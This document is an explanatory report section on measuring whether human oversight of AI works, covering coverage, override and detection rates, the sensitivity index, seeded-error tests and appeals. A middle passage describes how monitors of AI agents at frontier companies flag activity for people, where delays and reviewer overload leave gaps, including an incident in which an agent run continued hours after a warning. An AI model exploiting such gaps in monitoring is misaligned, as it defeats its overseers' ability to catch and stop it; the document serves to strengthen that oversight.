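The advisers also want the EU to enforce the AI Act effectively and avoid weakening existing law. Their advice, which doesn't bind the Commission, came four months after the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They call for Europe to build the capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. They also recommend reporting incidents and learning from near misses. The FCA has confirmed that it will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses.

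## What the usual measures of oversight show and miss

The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight but sets no test for it, so institutions mostly choose their own measures, and they tend to choose ones that are easy to count. In *What Good AI Governance Looks Like and How To Prove It*, a guide from the consulting firm Crowe, Minard and Mellendorf (2026) list what they think every organisation using AI should be able to measure. The list includes how many AI systems the organisation knows about, what percentage of them have completed a risk assessment or ethics review, and how often outputs lead to complaints. It also covers whether people can override a decision, but not how many errors they catch. The list is evidence of what consultants advise their clients to track, but it doesn't show that tracking these things prevents harm.

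The main standards also seem to let organisations choose what to measure. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) says that the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers proficiency, training, oversight processes and continuing evaluation. The paper proposes linking those activities to the errors that staff must be able to catch. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind Microsoft's certificate, requires organisations to define metrics for how well their AI governance works, according to Minard and Mellendorf. An organisation that defines its own metrics could count finished training courses and never find out whether its reviewers notice mistakes.

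### What auditors ask about a control

Auditors distinguish a control's design, implementation and operating effectiveness. A legal commentary on Mondaq applies this distinction to the common promise that a person will review AI outputs. Suppose the invented benefits office promises that a caseworker will check every application in the bottom tenth of the queue. The design is sound if reading the file would reveal a wrong ranking. The office has implemented the control if its software sends those files to a caseworker. The control operates effectively if, over the past six months, caseworkers found most of the wrong rankings and corrected them in time.

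Approval records help to establish the last point, but the Mondaq commentary warns that a well-documented process can still be ineffective. A record may show that someone clicked a button but not what they had looked at.

| Measure | Formula | What it mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Systems reviewed by experts ÷ systems that should be reviewed | Implementation |
| Policy updates per year | Updates ÷ years | Upkeep of the design |
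| Time to review | Time of decision − time of submission | Implementation |
| Share changed or stopped | Projects changed or stopped ÷ projects reviewed | Whether reviewers use their power |
| Override rate | Outputs rejected or changed ÷ outputs reviewed | Whether reviewers use their power |
| Detection rate | Wrong outputs caught ÷ all wrong outputs | Operating effectiveness |
| False override rate | Right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | Operating effectiveness |
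| Incident rate | Known incidents ÷ decisions | Outcomes, if people report them |
| Appeal success rate | Appeals won ÷ appeals decided | Outcomes for people who appeal |

### Coverage

An institution that lists 200 AI systems and has had experts review 180 of them can report coverage of 180 ÷ 200, or 90 per cent. If it also uses 100 unlisted systems that all need review, its actual coverage is 180 ÷ 300, or 60 per cent, and it may not know that the reported figure is too high.

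Minard and Mellendorf suggest reporting the percentage of known and unknown systems. An institution can't count unknown systems from its own inventory, but it can estimate their number with a separate search. Suppose auditors search purchase records and software logs without consulting the inventory, and find 60 AI systems, 40 of them listed in the inventory. The inventory then seems to contain about two thirds of the institution's systems, so if it lists 200, the institution would have about 300 in all. This assumes that the auditors were equally likely to find listed and unlisted systems. Listed systems are probably easier to find, in which case the true total is higher.

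The total can also fall for bad reasons, as when a US agency decides that an unfinished system is no longer high-impact.

The words "expert" and "reviewed" need definitions too. An expert should know the technology or the service well enough to find its faults, and should neither have built the system nor gain from its release. A system should count as reviewed only if the expert has examined the version now in use, including test results, the expert has recorded any concerns, and someone with authority has responded to them. Under a looser definition, an institution could count a short meeting about a version it has since replaced.

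Along with the percentage, the institution should report how risky the 20 unreviewed systems are, because 90 per cent coverage is much less reassuring if the other 10 per cent are used to decide who gets medical care. It should also report how many systems have changed substantially since their last review.

### Policy updates per year

The number of policy updates per year can show that a policy may need review, for example when an institution has started using AI agents but hasn't changed its policy for three years. Otherwise the count means almost nothing. A team can raise it by correcting job titles or publishing one revision in five parts, while a team that wrote a good policy the first time may have little to change. The count also gives major and minor revisions the same weight, as it does at Microsoft. Minard and Mellendorf don't include the measure in their list.

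Updates become informative when the institution records what prompted each one and what staff then did differently. The benefits office's log for a year might look like this:

| Update | Prompt | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| March | Scheduled annual review | None, apart from new job titles |
| June | New eligibility rules on 1 April | The supplier corrected the tool, and staff re-ranked 600 waiting claims |
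| September | Three successful appeals by people with two employers | The tool now sends conflicting income records to a caseworker |

The office made three updates, two of which affected applicants. The log also shows a delay. If the June correction took effect on the 20th, the tool ranked claims by the old rules for 80 days. A shorter delay next time would be an improvement, even if the number of updates stayed the same. The office should also check whether the September change worked by looking for later appeals with the same cause.

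### Time to review

"Time to review" can mean how long a case waits or how long someone spends examining it. A short wait is usually good. A short examination may mean that the reviewer is efficient or that nobody read the file. The second explanation seems more likely at Cigna, where reviewers reportedly spent seconds on each claim. An institution should report the two times separately. It can judge the examination time by comparing it with how long a few competent reviewers take on typical cases without a deadline. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development and security, compares the median review time with the time available for the decision and tracks queue length.

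The average wait is misleading if it covers only finished reviews. A board that clears nine easy projects in ten days each and leaves a difficult one untouched for a year can report an average of ten days. Reporting the number of open cases and the age of the oldest would reveal the delay.

When an AI system keeps acting while it waits for human review, the wait for a reviewer is only part of the time in which it can do harm. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines the most advanced AI developers, where software monitors AI agents and sends some of their activity to people. It divides the delay into the time from the agent's action to the software's warning, from the warning to human review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised a warning within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three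 minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company that measured only the time from warning to review would report a delay of three minutes, although the agent could have kept working for up to 168 minutes.

This measure can also show when reviewers risk being overloaded. Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week. At that rate, an incident that generated 5,000 warnings would take about two years to clear. Pistillo and colleagues, who give this example, accept that a company could speed up in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

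### Share of projects changed or stopped

A board that has never changed or stopped a project may have no influence, or teams may respect it so much that they drop their worst ideas before submitting them. A high share of projects changed or stopped is just as ambiguous, because a board can demand many small edits, and a team can deliberately include an obvious flaw for the board to remove.

The result also depends on what counts as a change. Suppose a board reviews 100 projects, stops two, requires new safeguards in eight and asks for clearer wording in 30. It could report that it changed or stopped 40 per cent of them, or 10 per cent if it left out the wording changes. Readers need the separate figures, with refusals, withdrawals and conditions defined beforehand. Microsoft's totals include none of these figures.

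The board should also check later whether teams met its conditions. If it required safeguards in eight projects and five never added them, its records would show eight improved projects when it had improved only three.

The usual measures don't show whether a board stopped the right projects. Submitting deliberately flawed proposals could test this, as GAO did when it sent research boards a proposal for a fictitious medical device. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that AI companies run a similar test to measure how often staff reject flawed proposals that seem to come from AI agents.

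### Two reviewers with the same override rate

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, and recommends comparing the operator's override rate with the machine's error rate. This is a good way to catch someone who approves nearly everything, provided there have been enough cases for errors to appear. However, an override rate that matches the error rate doesn't prove that anyone is checking.

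Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 wrong. Reviewer A overrides 5 per cent of the decisions at random, while Reviewer B reads the files.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 25 | 300 |
| Right outputs wrongly overridden | 475 | 190 |
| Override rate | 5.0 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| Detection rate | 5 per cent | 60 per cent |
| False override rate | 5 per cent | 2 per cent |
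| Errors left after review | 950 | 390 |

Without any review there would be 500 errors. Reviewer A misses 475 of them and adds another 475, nearly doubling the total. Reviewer B misses 200 and adds 190, leaving 110 fewer errors than with no review. Yet a manager who saw only the override rates would think the two reviewers worked in much the same way, and A's rate matches the system's error rate exactly. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the related point that a high correction rate isn't necessarily good oversight, and recommends combining such figures with a close reading of individual cases.

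### When review reduces errors

The example follows a general rule. Let N be the number of cases, e the system's error rate, d the reviewer's detection rate and f the false override rate. Before review there are N × e errors. Afterwards there are two kinds:

- errors the reviewer missed: N × e × (1 − d)
- errors the reviewer added: N × (1 − e) × f

Review reduces errors only if these add up to less than N × e. Subtracting the missed errors from both sides and dividing by N gives the condition:

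d × e > f × (1 − e)

The detection rate times the error rate must exceed the false override rate times one minus the error rate. B meets this condition, since 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030, which is more than 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. A fails it, since 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which is far less than 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

When a system improves, human review can start to add more errors than it removes. Suppose an update reduces the system's errors from 500 to 100, while Reviewer B catches errors and wrongly overrides right outputs at the same rates as before. B now catches 60 errors but wrongly overrides 198 of the 9,900 right outputs, leaving 238 errors, compared with 100 without review. By the same rule, review helps only if the error rate is above f ÷ (d + f), which for B is about 3.2 per cent. An institution should therefore measure its reviewers again whenever it updates the system.

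Real reviewers may fall well short of B. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted and 10 per cent of the correct ratings. In a yes-or-no task, reviewers who overrode the system at those rates would reduce errors only if it was wrong more than about 19 per cent of the time. The study used a rating scale, so the comparison is rough.

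The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a wrongly refused payment does ten times as much harm as a wrongly approved one, the institution should calculate the rates separately for refusals and approvals and weight the results by harm. A reviewer who adds several minor mistakes for each serious one she prevents may still be worth having. When there are more than two possible answers, d should include only the errors that the reviewer both catches and corrects, since she could replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

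### Skill and willingness to override

A reviewer can raise the detection rate simply by overriding more. Someone who rejected every output would catch every error. Gan and Gan therefore recommend a standard measure from the psychology of perception, the sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, higher percentages become positive and lower ones negative. A d′ of zero means the reviewer can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. Reviewer A scores zero because both of A's rates are 5 per cent. Reviewer B scores about 2.3.

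In one of Gan and Gan's simulated examples, a team catches 21.5 per cent of errors while rejecting 5 per cent of correct outputs. If the team becomes more suspicious and rejects 20 per cent of correct outputs, it catches 50.6 per cent of errors. Its detection rate has more than doubled, but its d′ is the same because the staff are no better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

The extra suspicion might still be worthwhile, for instance in an emergency where a missed error could kill someone. The sensitivity index measures the reviewer's skill, while the rule above shows whether a particular way of using that skill reduces errors. An institution needs both the detection rate and the false override rate to calculate the index or apply the rule.

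### Seeded-error tests

To calculate these rates, an institution has to know which outputs were wrong. It could have independent experts check a random sample, including outputs the reviewer accepted. But if 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, a sample of 400 will contain only about 20 errors. A seeded-error test avoids this problem by placing known errors among normal cases.

Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection. By 2000 the US aviation regulator was introducing the airport version, which adds fictional weapons to X-ray images. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), the software could also show a whole bag that didn't exist. It recorded each screener's responses, which officials would download to a Zip disk every three months.

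Airports still use this method, called threat image projection. The software typically adds fictional threats to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags. A screener who spots one must then examine the bag again with the fictional threat removed. The method gives screeners practice as well as a score. Real bombs are so rare that screeners might otherwise go years without finding one, and people are worse at spotting things they rarely see.

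The scores seem to reflect how well screeners detect real threats. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the fictional threats were more likely to catch the real items. Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2017 study cited in the paper found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

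An institution could run a similar test on people who review AI outputs. The benefits office might take closed claims whose correct outcome it knows, put an error in the tool's assessment of 50 of them (such as a missing payslip) and mix them into the caseworkers' normal queue. If the caseworkers catch 30 of the errors, their detection rate is 60 per cent.

### How many errors to plant

With only 50 planted errors, the 60 per cent catch rate is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 72 per cent, so the office couldn't tell whether its caseworkers catch just under half of such errors or nearly three quarters. If they caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 53 to 67 per cent.

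The test also needs plenty of correct outputs, because even a small false override rate can add many errors. At a 5 per cent error rate and 60 per cent detection, review reduces errors only if the false override rate is below about 3.2 per cent. If caseworkers wrongly override one of 50 correct outputs, the measured rate is 2 per cent, but the interval runs from about 0.4 to 10.5 per cent, so the office still wouldn't know whether review reduced errors. If they wrongly override 20 of 1,000, the interval is about 1.3 to 3.1 per cent, which is just enough to show that it did. Gan and Gan likewise found that adding correct cases made their estimate of d′ considerably more precise.

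Judging individuals takes even more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. This held only if the test was hard enough to keep average detection below 90 per cent. They cite advice to reach at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for someone's job. By the formula they used, 0.8 would take about 170 threats and 0.9 about 390. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) had already advised pooling data and using a large, representative set of threats. The benefits office shouldn't discipline a caseworker who missed six of ten planted errors, though it could reasonably offer her training.

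### Realism

A test with unrealistic errors can measure the wrong skill. The US regulator was already concerned about this when it introduced the airport software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned to compare screeners' performance on fictional and real threats. But the problem persisted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport. They judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65 per cent for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for threats placed in a bag. Screeners could learn to spot these flaws without getting better at finding weapons.

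Planted AI errors can have similar faults. An invented diagnosis might be absurd, or an altered summary might use a phrase the system never uses. Testers can reduce this risk by copying real errors from past audits. They should also vary the size of the errors, because planting only large ones will make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55 per cent of planted errors when the AI's rating was four points off, but only 29 per cent when it was two points off.

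Even a realistic test measures only the kinds of error it includes. Caseworkers who catch every missing payslip could still fail to notice that the tool ranks cash earners too low. An institution should first decide which errors it most needs to catch and then plant those in the test, as Gan and Gan recommend.

### Keeping the test safe

A planted error must never take effect, even if the reviewer misses it. A hospital can't let an invented diagnosis into a patient's record, and a software company can't release code with a deliberate security hole. The safest approach is to use copies of closed cases and have software block every planted output after the reviewer decides. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the planted errors, and the office should confirm after each test that it has removed them all. If testers alter a live case, the reviewer must also see the genuine output promptly,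 so that the test doesn't delay the applicant's decision.

### Reviewers who know about the test

People may check more carefully when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate detection in normal work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, also cautions that planted defects can overstate it. Keeping the tests secret won't fully solve this, because staff will soon work out what is happening and may resent it. The screeners in the airport study knew they were being monitored, and their scores still predicted who would catch a real item. An institution could tell reviewers that it tests them, but not when. It could then have experts recheck some ordinary cases and compare the share of natural errors the reviewers caught with the share of planted ones.

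If the tests also make reviewers more alert, that benefit may fade once the tests stop. A single test before an audit could therefore greatly overstate how well the same reviewers perform in the following months.

Tests should also include some cases without the reviewers' usual software. In another of Gan and Gan's simulations, an organisation with an excellent automated checker catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works but only 21.5 per cent when it first fails, because staff have stopped practising. An organisation with a weaker checker catches 86.8 per cent before the failure and 75.0 per cent just after it. These results come from a model, but they show how an organisation could have a high detection rate and still do badly when its software fails. American nuclear regulators require licensed reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and to pass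 an operating test every year, so they measure practice and ability separately.

### Testing reviewers at AI companies

Some fields routinely test people with planted cases. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers know but the laboratory does not, or face sanctions. Apollo Research has run similar tests on the software monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues, who work there, report that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

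Testing only the reviewers would not be enough at these companies. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, and people see about 50 of them. Suppose software passes 40 per cent of planted flaws to a reviewer, who catches 60 per cent of those. The reviewer then catches only 24 per cent of all the planted flaws (0.40 × 0.60). Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to plant flaws throughout their agents' activity and report the share that gets past both software and people. Apollo has an interest in more testing, but counts of reviewed records can't provide that figure.

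### Incidents and successful appeals

Counts of incidents and appeals reflect actual harm more closely than any count of reviews, but they include only the cases that people report. A hospital that makes reporting easier may see its reported incident rate rise while its patients become safer. No reported incidents could mean that the system is safe, or that staff are afraid to report.

Low appeal numbers are equally hard to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not know how to appeal or may fear that complaining will count against them. It recommends testing whether people can use the procedure, and reporting how long appeals take, how often they lead to a correction, whether people are satisfied with the remedy and whether the same problem returns. The institution should also verify that a different person reconsiders the case.

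The success rate of appeals can overstate the error rate of the original decisions, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 applications, 500 people appeal and 400 win. The success rate is 80 per cent, but those 400 cases show only that at least 4 per cent of refusals were wrong. To estimate the rest, the office could re-examine a random sample of 200 refusals that nobody appealed. If it finds ten mistakes, or 5 per cent, there are probably about another 475 wrong refusals among the 9,500 that nobody appealed, though the number could plausibly be from 260 to 850.

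A sample with no errors can also be too small to justify ending review. *Counting the Bandages* suggests a rule of thumb for deciding when to stop reviewing a type of task: divide 3 by the highest acceptable error rate, and check at least that many outputs without finding a mistake. An office that could accept one error in 100 would need about 300 clean checks, so 50 would not be enough.

### Comparing results with and without review

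Among other measures, participants at the Dagstuhl seminar suggested measuring how an AI system performs with and without oversight (Langer and colleagues). This is the most direct way to find out whether reviewers prevent errors, and an office that saves the system's original outputs can do it with fairly little work. The office would take a random sample of cases, have independent experts determine the right answer in each, and count the errors before and after review. In every 10,000 cases, errors would fall from 500 to 390 with Reviewer B and rise from 500 to 950 with Reviewer A.

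The experts should not know what the system or the reviewer decided, since either decision could influence them. They may also disagree about difficult cases, so the office should report how often they do. An error count doesn't measure harm, which is the standard Gaube and colleagues use to judge oversight, so the office would also need to record how long each wrongly ranked applicant waited and what happened to them in the meantime.
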